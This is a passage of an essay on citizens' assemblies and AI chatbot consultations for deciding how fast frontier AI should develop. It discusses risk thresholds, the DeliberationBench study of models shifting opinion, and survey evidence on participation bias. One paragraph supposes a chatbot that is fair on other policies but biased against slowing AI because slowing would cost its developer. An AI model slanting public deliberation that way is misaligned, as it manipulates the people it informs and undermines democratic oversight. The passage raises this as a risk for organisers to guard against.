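Setting a risk threshold involves both values and facts, so the task can't be split neatly between citizens and experts. Suppose an assembly decides that frontier development must stop if the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 exceeds 5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues' specialists put the risk far above 5 per cent and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put it well below, largely because they defined catastrophe differently. The definition is partly a question of values, so whoever chose the definition and the expert panel would have made the assembly's decision for it.

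The philosopher Richard Rudner made a more general version of this point in 1953. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. An evaluator who reports that a model is "safe enough to release" has made such a judgement, even if the report contains only test results.

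Value judgments also depend on facts. Someone might accept a small risk of disaster to cure a common cancer, but not to get a better shopping assistant. The same person might accept more risk after learning that a slowdown would only let a less careful developer take the lead. Members asked to set a risk threshold before hearing about benefits and rival developers would lack facts that could change their answer.

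An assembly could deal with some of this by deciding how to handle disagreement. It might decide, for example, that development must pause if at least a quarter of a suitably varied panel of experts puts the risk above 1 per cent, and that the burden of proof falls on the developer rather than the regulator. Experts would supply the estimates, and members would decide how much doubt to tolerate. The two groups would have to agree on definitions, so they would need to meet more than once.

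### When AI does the teaching

In the chatbot tier, AI models would ask the public questions about AI, explain the issues and summarise the answers, so their influence on opinion matters a great deal. *DeliberationBench* tried to judge whether such influence is healthy by comparing it with the changes in opinion seen in earlier Deliberative Polls. In the experiment, 4,088 people in the United States discussed 65 policy proposals with six leading models. The models changed people's opinions substantially, and on the whole in the same direction as deliberation had.

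This is encouraging, since a model that merely promoted its developer's interests would be unlikely to match the polls. But the match was a tendency across many proposals, and any one proposal can easily be an exception. Deliberative Polls are also an imperfect standard, because their briefings may steer participants. And few other policies would cost a model's developer as much as slowing AI, so a model could be fair about taxes and schools but biased about whether the development of newer models should be delayed.

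Many people may not want to take part. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and told each, at random, about deliberation in which either AI or humans handled tasks such as moderation. Those told about the AI version were less willing to join and expected the discussion to be worse. The effect was stronger among those who saw AI as risky and weaker among those who saw it as beneficial.

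A chatbot consultation on AI's pace could understate support for a slowdown if people worried about AI are less likely to take part. Suppose half the population is worried, and 80 per cent of the worried and 40 per cent of everyone else want a slowdown, so overall support is 60 per cent. If 10 per cent of the worried and 20 per cent of the others take part, the worried will make up only a third of participants, and measured support will be 53 per cent. A hundred million participants would not correct this. Organisers could offer human facilitators and paper questionnaires, and compare the answers with those of a random sample, though both would sacrifice some of the speed that makes chatbots attractive.

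### What exists so far

As of early December 2026, no government or company appears to have commissioned a global assembly on the pace of AI. The closest effort is Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. Its interim secretariat is Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data and AI. About 30 organisations support the campaign, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and Missions Publiques, which helped run Belgium's panel.

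The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026, around the time of its events in Geneva. In the executive summary, the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* argues that AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash unless the people it affects help to shape decisions. It proposes to link local deliberation with global forums. At the end of July the campaign sent recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN discussion forum that the General Assembly created in 2025. The Dialogue cannot order a developer to slow down, and the campaign's stated goals do not mention the pace of frontier AI.

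Organisers can begin without holding a single worldwide event. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) listed several models for global deliberation on AI. In one, partners in different countries hold local dialogues within a common framework, and a global report combines the findings. In another, an expert body pays existing assemblies to consider questions about AI.

In September 2026 the Citizens' Track held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The toolkit could include one standard question on whether frontier developers should slow down, and under what conditions, which members would answer before and after deliberating. If every country used the same question and had a control group, the results would show whether Americans and Chinese people who had heard the same arguments wanted the same pace. Both governments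 could learn something from the results even if they didn't trust them.
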